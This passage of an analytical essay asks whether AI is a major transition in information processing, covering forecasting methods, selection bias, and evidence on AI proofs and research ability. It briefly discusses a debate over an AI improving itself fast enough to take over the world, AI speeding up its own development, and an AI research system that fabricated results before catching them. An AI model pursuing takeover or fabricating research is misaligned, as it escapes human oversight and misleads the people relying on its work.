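2. He groups them into 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023.
3. He assumes that all 14 are equally important.
4. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If importance is always the same, the complexity added is simply 1 divided by the gap, in arbitrary units.
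5. He fits a bell-shaped curve to the results. The curve has three adjustable numbers, which set its size, its steepness and the position of its peak.

The table shows the most recent milestones.

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
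| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | 29 (forecast) | 0.035 (forecast) |

AI has no measured value because the next milestone hasn't happened, so the curve is based on 13 points. The curve gives AI a value of 0.035, which implies a gap of 28.6 years (1 / 0.035) and puts the next milestone in 2052. A version that uses only the 56 entries for events mentioned at least twice gives 2050. Modis concludes that complexity is now at its peak and will accumulate more slowly from here on.

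Much of this follows from the definitions. AI ranks beside the Internet because Modis assumed that every milestone on the list is equally important, so the paper gives no evidence about how important AI is. He calculates the rise in complexity from the shrinking gaps between milestones and doesn't measure it in any other way, for instance by counting the parts of an economy or the links between them.

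The definition also makes a milestone's score depend on when the next one occurs. Modis had expected the next milestone after the Internet in about 2033, which would have given the Internet a score of 0.026. When he dated AI to 2023 instead, the Internet's score rose to 0.036. If he had accepted Facebook, launched in 2004, as a milestone, the score would have been 0.11. His new list does include social media, but in the same entry as AI and big data.

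The predicted decline comes from the choice of curve. Each of the 13 gaps between milestones is shorter than the one before, so there is no decline in the data so far. A bell-shaped curve has to come down eventually, and Modis chose one because he thinks complexity in general rises and then falls, as it does when someone stirs cream into coffee. If the next gap instead shrank in the same proportion as the last one did, from 44 years to 28, the next milestone would come in about 2041. Modis also says that milestones before the Renaissance hardly affect where the curve bends, which leaves five points to determine three numbers.

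His earlier forecasts give some idea of how well the method works. Using the older list of 28 milestones, Modis compared a bell-shaped curve with an exponential one. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the bell-shaped curve predicted the next one in about 2033. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024; first published in 2022), he reported that none of the five had appeared and kept his forecast of 2033.

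By his own count, the exponential curve did badly. But the bell-shaped curve was also wrong. He expected change to slow down, and the milestone came ten years earlier than the curve predicted, after a gap of only 28 years. The forecast was also hard to prove wrong, because it didn't specify what the next milestone would be, and he decided both what counted and when it had arrived. Someone who dated modern AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would get a gap of 17 years. The two-year range in the new forecast, 2050 to 2052, is only the difference between two versions of the same data, so it doesn't show how precise the forecast is.

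## Are the examples chosen after the fact?

A list-maker who avoided logarithmic spacing altogether could still pick events in a way that makes the next one look more momentous than it is. Three faults can have this effect:

- choosing events because everyone knows they succeeded;
- following only the line of descent that leads to us, and so ignoring the branches where the same innovation led somewhere else;
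- leaving out similar innovations that had modest effects.

Choosing examples because they are known to be important, and then treating their importance as evidence about the next case, is selection after the fact. But modest cases can also be left out by accident. A historian who tries to list every method of copying text, successful or not, might still remember the printing press and the photocopier but forget the hectograph, a tray of gelatine that 19th-century offices used to make a few dozen copies of a letter.

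### Following one branch

The winner of a knockout tournament with 128 players wins seven matches in a row. Someone who studied only those seven matches would conclude that players always win, although half the players in every round lose. Tracing our ancestry selects cases in the same way. All our ancestors lived long enough to have offspring, and humans came after every new ability they had.

Other branches of life had the same start. Bacteria also keep their genes in DNA, yet Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought they were probably no more complex today than two billion years ago. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of large-scale evolution, reports that many well-known novelties, including multicellular bodies, came with a burst of new species in some groups but not in others. Flamingos and anteaters look strikingly different from their ancestors, but neither group has many species.

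The habit of looking back along one branch of the tree of life is at least as old as the Great Chain of Being, a ranking of organisms from lower to higher that dates back to Aristotle. *The Miscellaneous Transitions in Evolution* (McShea and Simpson, 2011) begins with Mark Twain's joke that if the Eiffel Tower represented the world's history, humanity's share would be the skin of paint on the knob at the top, and anybody could see that the tower was built for the paint.

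McShea and Simpson treat the ranking as a hypothesis rather than dismissing it as vanity. They allow that people may have noticed something real without being able to say what it is. The steps that lead to us, such as from bacterium to protist to multicellular animal, or from fish to reptile to mammal to human, would then have what they call "theoretical unity", meaning that some objective property would rise at every step. The task is to find a scale on which reptiles score higher than fish and lower than mammals. They first suggest intelligence, energy use and fitness, and leave the search open to others.

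An open search can succeed by luck. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, so a property unrelated to the Great Chain would still put fish, reptiles, mammals and humans in the expected order about one time in 24. A researcher who tried a few dozen properties would probably find one that worked. The 1995 list is a harder test because its eight entries can be ordered in 40,320 ways. A property that rose at every step would be hard to attribute to chance, unless it tends to grow over time anyway.

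McShea and Simpson call the transitions on the 1995 list "miscellaneous" in their title. Okasha reports their worry that "major transition" has come to cover any event an author considers important enough, by whatever measure. If no single property links the entries, they may seem to form a series mainly because we look back at them from its end. Of the eight entries, only animal colonies lie entirely outside the lineage that led to humans.

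On Freethought Blogs, Herron denies that the theory treats evolution as progress. The 1995 book has a section called "The fallacy of progress", compares life to a branching tree, and states that complexity has increased only in some lineages. This is a fair defence of the two biologists, but a forecaster who borrows their list tends to ask what followed DNA in our own lineage, when it would be more useful to ask what usually followed it. The same problem arises in human history when a list includes printing in Mainz but omits metal type in Korea.

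### Five successes out of 200

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of cases matters. Suppose people have made 200 innovations in handling information, and five of them had enormous effects. A forecaster wants to know the chance that a new innovation will also have enormous effects.

| How the forecaster counts | Cases | Enormous effects | Apparent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every innovation | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
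| Only the famous successes | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| All that meet a criterion stated in advance | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All that meet a criterion trimmed to fit the successes | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The criterion stated in advance is useful. All five successes meet it, along with only 20 of the 195 other innovations, so meeting it raises the chance of an enormous effect from 2.5% to 20%, though most innovations that meet it still have no such effect. If these 25 cases are a random sample of innovations that meet the criterion, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance runs from about 7% to 41%.

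Forgetting also has a large effect. If the forecaster applies the same criterion but can't remember 15 of the 20 modest cases, they will count five successes in ten cases and estimate a 50% chance of success.

A forecaster can end up with a trimmed criterion without cheating. Suppose the forecaster compares the five successes on 64 irrelevant features, each of which half of all innovations have. The chance that all five successes have a given feature, or that all five lack it, is 1 in 16, so they will match on about four features by luck. Adding those four to the criterion leaves the five successes but cuts the 20 modest cases to about one, so the new criterion seems to be right about 80% of the time. A new case that meets it still has only a 20% chance of success, because the added features have nothing to do with success.

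### Information technologies that rarely make the lists

Real candidates for the missing cases are easy to find. The usual informational criteria are that an innovation brought a new information carrier, or changed how people store, copy or send information. All six innovations in the table meet at least one.

| Innovation | New information carrier? | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes, sheets of plant fibre | Storing and copying text became cheaper |
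| Postal networks | No | Letters travelled faster, and to more places |
| Telegraph | No lasting one, only electrical pulses | Messages could outrun any messenger |
| Photography | Yes, light-sensitive plates and film | People could record a scene without drawing it, and print many copies from one negative |
| Microfilm | Yes, film with tiny images of pages | A library could keep years of newspapers in a cabinet and copy them cheaply |
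| Broadcasting | No lasting one, only radio waves | One speaker could reach millions of people at once |

None of the six is among the usual five milestones, but it is hard to exclude them all without also excluding some of the five. A rule requiring new processing would exclude all six, but also writing and printing. A rule requiring a lasting record would exclude the telegraph and broadcasting, but not paper, photography or microfilm. Nervous systems qualify partly because they carry signals quickly across a body, and the telegraph did much the same across a continent.

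Their effects were modest only compared with what people claim for the milestones. Paper may deserve a place on the list, since cheap printing depended on it. Microfilm is a clearer case of a good idea that changed little outside libraries and archives. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk called the memex, in which a researcher could store a library on microfilm and link documents to one another. Nobody built it, and computers eventually did both.

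### Were the unique innovations unique?

If an innovation appeared many times, the other appearances show what it usually led to. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, in 2006 the palaeobiologist Geerat Vermeij reviewed 23 major evolutionary innovations that biologists thought were unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and another 55 that had evolved more than once. So even among prominent innovations, about 70% were known to have evolved more than once.

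Older innovations were more likely to look unique. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* summarises Vermeij's explanation that evidence is lost over time. If a trait evolved in five lineages and four of them died out without leaving fossils, biologists would find it in only one and call it unique. Vermeij concluded that repeated evolution has probably been common throughout the history of life.

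Nobody can count lineages that left no trace, and the same pattern would appear if the oldest innovations really did happen only once. Biologists usually take a unique innovation as a sign that it was unlikely to evolve, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes. A third possibility is that early successes prevented later ones. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that life found two separate ways to live on light early on, and that those two then occupied the available niches. Later attempts may have started easily but been unable to compete. On that view, the origin of eukaryotic cells could also look like a rare accident only because the first success shut out the rest.

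More recently, Vermeij and his colleague Tracy Thomson surveyed a whole group of animals, the molluscs. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* reports that they identified 96 unique traits, such as the coiled shell and the toothed tongue, that molluscs evolved over 540 million years. The first 46 evolved within 96 million years, about one every two million years. The other 50 took the remaining 444 million years, about one every nine million. New mollusc traits therefore became less frequent over time, while milestones in lists that follow our own ancestors arrive faster and faster.

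Vermeij thinks human inventions follow the same pattern, with unique events at the beginning and repetition later. This is in tension with his 2006 argument that old innovations look unique mainly because the evidence is poor. He acknowledges that the mollusc survey also has a selection problem, because biologists see only the traits that were successful enough to last.

### How often does technology jump?

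The research group AI Impacts tried to count failures as well as successes for human technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas. The researchers worked roughly as follows:

1. They collected possible examples of sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions.
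2. They chose measures for each example, such as the weight of cotton that one person could clean in a day, and gathered historical figures.
3. At each point they compared the actual figure with the one that the earlier trend predicted, and converted the difference into years of progress.

Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years, and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure plainly departed from it.

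| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a large, robust jump at some point. The researchers had looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so they treat this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even so, 18 trends had no jump of ten years or more.

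*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes all the large, robust jumps to ten events: the first great Egyptian pyramid, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and a new superconductor. Only the two cables were information technologies.

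A jump doesn't have to lead to anything important. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years, and its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay cable. Conversely, Grace found no robust jump from penicillin, Whitney's cotton gin or the printing press. The study measures how sudden progress was, not how important it was. A list of famous inventions is therefore a poor guide to how often progress is sudden.

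The figures for books show how easily hindsight can single out one event. The study's measure counts the books that Western Europe produced in the previous hundred years. AI Impacts calculated a jump of 180 years in this measure in 1500, shortly after the press arrived, but it also found jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, when scribes copied every book by hand. Someone who looked only at 1500 would think the jump after printing was unique. Since most of the figures are a century apart, a jump of this size may mean little. The faster growth in book production after the press arrived is a clearer change.

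Book prices are no more conclusive. In England they fell sharply after printing was introduced, but they had also fallen sharply around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment. The economic historian Gregory Clark found only 32 prices from before 1450, so the size and cause of the earlier fall are both uncertain.

The result also depends on the measure, so anyone who can choose the measure after seeing the result can make the telegraph look like either a revolution or a routine improvement. The first transatlantic cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a very short message by the equivalent of 2,085 years of earlier progress. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found smooth progress from 1840 to 2015 when it combined how much information a system could carry with how far it could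 carry it.

### Does a theory solve the problem?

Currie, in *Mass Extinctions as Major Transitions*, thinks critics are too quick to call Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list ad hoc. Both of their 1995 criteria come from evolutionary theory, because new kinds of individual and new ways of passing on information change how evolution works. They left out flight, vision, warm blood and the conquest of land because none of these changed how information passes between generations. If they had just been listing successes, they would surely have included them. They did overlook plastids, but Currie points out that a list based on a principle can still contain mistakes.

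This is a good reply to the charge that the list is arbitrary, but it doesn't make the list suitable for forecasting. Currie distinguishes the source of a transition, such as the merger of two cells, from its outcome, such as a vast range of new species. The 1995 definition mentions only sources, but Currie suspects it implicitly restricts outcomes too, since many small mergers would otherwise qualify. If so, a list can be based on a theory and still include only events that were successful.

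The restriction does little harm in Currie's example, because the biologists mainly want to know how a population can start to evolve under different rules. But a forecaster needs the unimpressive mergers too, to estimate how often a given source leads to a given outcome. Szathmáry's class of limited transitions includes some of the mergers that the restriction leaves out, such as lichens.

Currie also doubts that the theory explains the transitions as well as it is supposed to. Szathmáry's account of eukaryotic cells depends on how much energy mitochondria supply, and his account of human societies depends on grandmothers and on when language evolved. None of these details comes from a general model of cooperation. Currie concludes that major transitions are not a natural kind, which weakens any inference from one transition to the next.

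Another possible reply is that people can settle on criteria before they judge AI. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry published theirs in 1995, so they could not have designed them to include language models. But they already knew how eukaryotes and language had turned out, so their criteria could be fair to AI and still fit those earlier successes too closely.

### Could anyone have recognised a transition in advance?

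Hindsight would matter less if an observer could have identified the earlier transitions as they began. The question of whether one could have came up in 2008, when Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI might improve itself fast enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagines two observers arguing about the first humans with language. They know the history of the universe but have never come across an intelligence. Believer notes that evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to create a complex new adaptation, and predicts that brains will create complex things by building on one another's work. Skeptic takes this to mean that brains might be about 50% faster than evolution.

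Skeptic's guess was sensible given what had happened so far, but it was far off. People got from the first powered flight to a non-stop Atlantic crossing in 16 years. The dialogue is a good answer to the claim that nothing could be much faster than what came before. Believer also gives a reason an observer could have checked at the time, which is that language lets many brains add to the same design.

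An observer of early life could have reasoned in a similar way. Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover*, another post from the debate, is about the first replicators. Someone who examined a molecule that could copy any sequence of bases might have worked out that the number of possible messages was practically endless. They would have found it much harder to foresee cells or brains, or to guess that brains were billions of years away.

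But Yudkowsky wrote Believer's lines knowing that brains had succeeded. A fair test would need a Believer for every candidate, including those that came to little, and Hanson supplied one of those. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better tools, use those to build even better ones, and so on. By 1968 his team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The plan looked ideal for runaway improvement, and Engelbart understood the technology years before almost anyone else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Although his ideas spread widely, his team never became radically more productive than others, even at improving its own tools.

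In his comments on Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart and human brains partly to how quickly each one's output becomes an input to further improvement. That may be correct, but he was explaining a failure he already knew about, so the condition needs testing on other cases to show that it does more than exclude this one. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which cases were successes. Hanson included farming, but Yudkowsky thought it set too low a standard and counted only two earlier takeovers.

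Public enthusiasm is also an unreliable guide. New York held a parade for the 1858 transatlantic cable, which stopped working after about a month.

In the invented example, a Skeptic who expected modest effects from all 25 innovations that met the criterion would be right 20 times, while a Believer who expected enormous effects would be right only five times. That doesn't make the Skeptic's advice better, because a one-in-five chance of an enormous effect is worth preparing for even though the preparations will probably be unnecessary.

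### Rules for a list that could support a forecast

A list could give a forecaster a real probability if the people who made it followed six rules:

1. Define the events by what they do, for example "a new carrier from which people or machines can copy text", and keep their consequences out of the definition.
2. Fix the definition before judging AI or any other case. If it has to change later, apply the new version to every case again.
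3. Look for cases in sources that include failures, such as patent records or a complete survey of one group of animals. Follow every branch, which means Korean type as well as German, and comb jellies as well as vertebrates.
4. Choose a measure of the effects and a deadline before looking at the results. Writing took centuries to show what it could do, so without a deadline nobody can ever record a failure.
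5. Ask one group of people to decide which cases meet the definition and another to rate their effects. Nobody can forget what happened after Gutenberg, so this will work best for obscure cases.
6. Develop the definition on half of the cases and test it on the other half. Then report how many succeeded out of how many, with a margin of error.

Herron's single criterion satisfies the first rule, but none of the five usual milestones meets that criterion. A similar list of ways of handling information would probably need dozens of entries, most of them things like the hectograph.

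## Is AI a new way of processing information?

A fair test of AI needs criteria that someone could equally apply to DNA, a printing press or a microfilm reader. Six of them come from what the earlier milestones changed:

- Carrier: does the information sit in something that copies accurately?
- Range: how many kinds of message can the system hold and work on?
- Speed: how quickly does it produce a result?
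- Interpretation: can it turn information into new information, or into action, without a person to interpret it?
- New knowledge: can it find out things that nobody knew?
- Independence: can it do without people for energy, hardware and goals?

Ordinary computers already did well on several of these, so AI deserves its own place on a list only for what it adds.

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer starts with a network whose weights are random numbers and uses it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. After each prediction, a program adjusts the weights to make the error a little smaller. In later training, people rate the model's answers, or software checks whether a calculation or code is right. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished model follows, so developers are no longer limited to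 automating what they can describe.

### The case for a transition

According to Qi, earlier machines made it easier to store, send and find information, but people still had to interpret it, and that skill was hard to pass on. A scientific paper, for example, gives the result and the method but usually leaves out the failed attempts, the practical tricks and the reasons for dropping one approach and trying another. Each new student has to relearn much of this from experience. Qi expects AI to absorb some of this knowledge, and suggests that scientists could one day publish an AI agent with their results, so that readers could ask it why they chose a particular approximation. Qi would judge whether AI has become a collaborator by whether it contributes as much as a graduate student who earns authorship on a paper.

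The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar distinction in *Nexus* (2024). A printing press or a radio set can spread an idea but can't come up with one. Harari considers AI the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself, and so a member of the information network rather than a link between its human members. In one of his main examples, which predates chatbots, Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts about the Rohingya minority in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, although nobody at the company had programmed them to favour hatred.

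The physicist Max Tegmark classifies living things by what they can redesign. In Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, he defines life broadly, as any process that can keep its complexity and replicate. He calls a living thing's body its hardware, and its knowledge and ways of behaving its software. This gives three stages:

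- Life 1.0 evolves both. A bacterium that swims towards sugar follows a rule in its DNA, and can't learn a better one.
- Life 2.0 evolves its hardware but designs much of its software. People learn languages and trades, and choose some of what they learn.
- Life 3.0 designs both.

Tegmark estimates that the connections in a human brain can store 100 terabytes, about 100,000 times as much as human DNA. A baby couldn't be born speaking perfect English, because its DNA can't store enough information. On his scale from Life 1.0 to Life 3.0, Tegmark allows for intermediate cases. He suggests 1.1 for mice and 2.1 for people, who can already fit themselves with pacemakers and artificial knees.

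A pocket calculator isn't Life 3.0, because people designed its hardware and software. A system that produced brilliant ideas could meet Harari's criterion but still fail Tegmark's if people kept designing every new version of it.

### The case for a smaller step

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. They think it is a mistake to see the models as developing minds. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training text.

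The comparison with markets is the least obvious. The price of wheat sums up what millions of buyers and sellers know about wheat, although none of them knows all of it. The price leaves out nearly every detail, but people still find it useful. Similarly, a language model is an incomplete summary of a huge amount of text, and people can use it to do new things with that text, such as turning ornate prose into plain language.

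Markets are also a difficulty for Harari, because long before computers, prices were information that no single person had produced. But a market needs people to make their own decisions at every step, while an AI model can work through a problem with nobody taking part.

Farrell and colleagues don't think AI's effects will be small. They point out that print and markets were central to the social upheavals of the 18th and 19th centuries, and say nobody yet knows whether AI will match them. They expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in new ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago.

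In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They separate this process into several steps, each with its own speed limit: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. A better model speeds up only the early steps.

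Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, turns some of this into testable predictions. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They warned readers not to change their minds about the thesis because of a single disappointing model or breakthrough, since the thesis predicts slow effects even if AI improves quickly.

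But slow effects would not show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls that inference a non sequitur. Eukaryotic cells, for example, were a new kind of organism, yet they took about a billion years to transform the ecosystems around them. So Qi could be right about what AI is, and Narayanan could also be right about how long its effects will take.

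| View | What AI is | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi | The third transformation, after life and language | Practical know-how spreads by copying, and research reorganises around it | Models keep failing at the unwritten parts of expert work |
| Harari | A new member of the information network | More and more ideas and decisions come from machines | AI only repeats what people have already written |
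| Tegmark | A possible route to Life 3.0 | Systems redesign their own software and hardware, perhaps within a century | AI can't improve itself without people |
| Farrell and colleagues | A cultural and social technology | Effects like those of print and markets, with poor results in unfamiliar situations | Models do well on problems unlike anything in their training data |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A general-purpose technology | Large economic effects, but over decades | Productivity soars within a few years |

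### What a copied model contains

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file, so computers can copy them as accurately as any other file. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits. On a hard drive that fails to read one bit in 10¹⁴, about one copy in 60 would contain an unreadable bit, and the computer could fetch that part again from another copy. Computers could copy files this accurately long before language models existed, so this accuracy is not a reason to call AI a new way of processing information.

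Copying a language model differs from copying most earlier software because the file contains abilities that nobody could have typed in, such as detecting when a letter of complaint sounds too angry. A payroll program, by contrast, contains rules that somebody worked out and typed in. Copying learned abilities isn't entirely new, since developers in the 2010s were already copying networks that had learned to recognise images. But each of those networks did one narrow job, whereas a single language model can draft a contract, explain a poem and find the fault in a program.

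A model's weights can be copied from one computer to another almost perfectly, but copying what people know into the weights is much less accurate. Training keeps general patterns better than details, and the training text records only what people wrote, not everything they knew how to do. A master carpenter's sense of how a piece of wood will split gets into the weights only as far as somebody has described it. Qi's claim about know-how depends on this less accurate step, so we have to test it by how well models do work that requires unwritten skill.

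Computers could also store text, sound, pictures and video long before 2022. But they couldn't match photographs to their captions unless somebody had labelled them. Models can now describe a picture in words, draw one from a description or summarise a recording. AI therefore greatly expands what machines can do with messages, though it adds little to the range of messages they can store.

### Proofs that nobody wrote

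Mathematics is the clearest test of whether AI can produce new knowledge, because a proof is either valid or not and experts know which problems were open. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains a result that Anthropic released in November 2026. It concerns two formulas for turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

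determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

In a larger table, both formulas use one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the rest. A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion products. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of rows, *n*. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant asked whether the permanent has one too.

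Anthropic's paper proves that it doesn't, at least for methods that use only addition and multiplication. Any such method needs at least about

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))

steps, where *c* is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The two forms are equal because *n* is 2^(log *n*). In the second form, the power of *n* itself keeps growing as the table gets larger, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. The best-known human programme for attacking the problem relied on algebraic geometry. Anthropic's proof uses almost none, and reaches the answer by a different route that includes diagonalisation, a technique from the 19th century.

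Another result shows the difference from ordinary computing more directly. It concerns the fewest colours needed to paint every point of an endless flat surface so that no two points exactly one metre apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was at least four and at most seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the minimum to five by finding an arrangement of 1,581 points that can't be painted this way with four colours. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that its model had raised the minimum to six, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch assumed that the model had cleverly searched for a larger arrangement.

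It hadn't, as Gasarch (2026) explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. The proof first shows that if five colours were enough, there would also be a mathematically well-behaved five-colour painting. It then shows that no such painting exists. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved paintings before, but using them to settle the question for all paintings was new.

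These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that AI only repeats what people have written. They also count against the expectation that models will do badly on anything unfamiliar, although each proof combines ideas already in the literature, as most human proofs do. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) uses the complaint that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly as a joke about mathematicians.

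### Does anyone still have to read them?

Anthropic's proof has a version in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. A machine can therefore both find a proof and check it. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the theorem they had in mind, because Lean can also verify a proof of the wrong statement. Gasarch also reports that even experts found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, and expects people to produce clearer versions in time. But Fortnow asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to rewrite one of the most important papers and got a better version, so AI can help explain proofs to people too.

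AI has also produced a large amount of new mathematics. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes the evening in October when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and estimates that theoretical computer science made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Some of the manuscripts are dated about two weeks earlier, so they took longer than an evening to produce. Fortnow adds that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

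People were already close to some of the answers. Hours before OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted progress he had made on it with Levent Alpöge. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started.

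Fortnow doubts that AI will soon settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been resolved. He believes it needs techniques AI won't invent on its own. His earlier expectations are a reason for caution about this one. In 2022 he wrote that the field was far from an AI that could fill in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he hadn't imagined that AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

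### Work that nobody can check automatically

The research organisation METR measures progress on a wider set of tasks, most of them in software. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers.

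The results are much weaker where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

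OpenAI's figures suggest a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. That would put the time horizon for this work at a few hours at most, compared with up to 27 hours for METR's checkable tasks. The two sets of tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but research at OpenAI seems to involve a good deal that METR's software tasks leave out.

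Kapoor's team at Princeton devised a test that comes close to the one Qi proposed. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese text of a news report from *Nature*, describes how it worked:

1. The team chose two new papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other about detecting faults in a type of neural network.
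2. It gave an AI system the research question behind each paper, six days and $3,000 worth of computing.
3. The system did its own research and wrote its own paper.
4. The authors of the original papers scored the results out of six.

They gave the AI papers scores of two and one. The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck, wrote a plausible survey of earlier work and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when a method failed. It judged its own work too leniently, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused.

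These failures suggest that the system lacks almost exactly the know-how that Qi says a scientific paper leaves out, such as when to abandon an approach. A graduate student with these scores wouldn't be listed as an author. The test is limited because it covers only two papers and the judges had just answered the same questions themselves. The system also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed, and some researchers think that tighter controls around the model would have prevented some of these failures.

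A second test had a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is again a single example, but here the score didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

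The difference probably comes partly from how developers train models. If software can check an answer, a model can practise on millions of problems without waiting for anyone. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, so models have much less to practise on. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the gap between the two kinds of work is widening. If so, AI can already take over a lot of processing from people, but somebody still has to decide which problems are worth the effort.

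### Goals, chips and electricity

For now, people mostly make that decision. People posed the open problems and gave OpenAI's model the list. They also wrote most of the text that models learn from. Training with automatic checks reduces this dependence on people, because a model can get better at mathematics by practising instead of reading more human proofs. But developers still choose what it practises.

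AI has come closest to independence in designing its own software. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the development of new AI at the company. As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders can't fully examine the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

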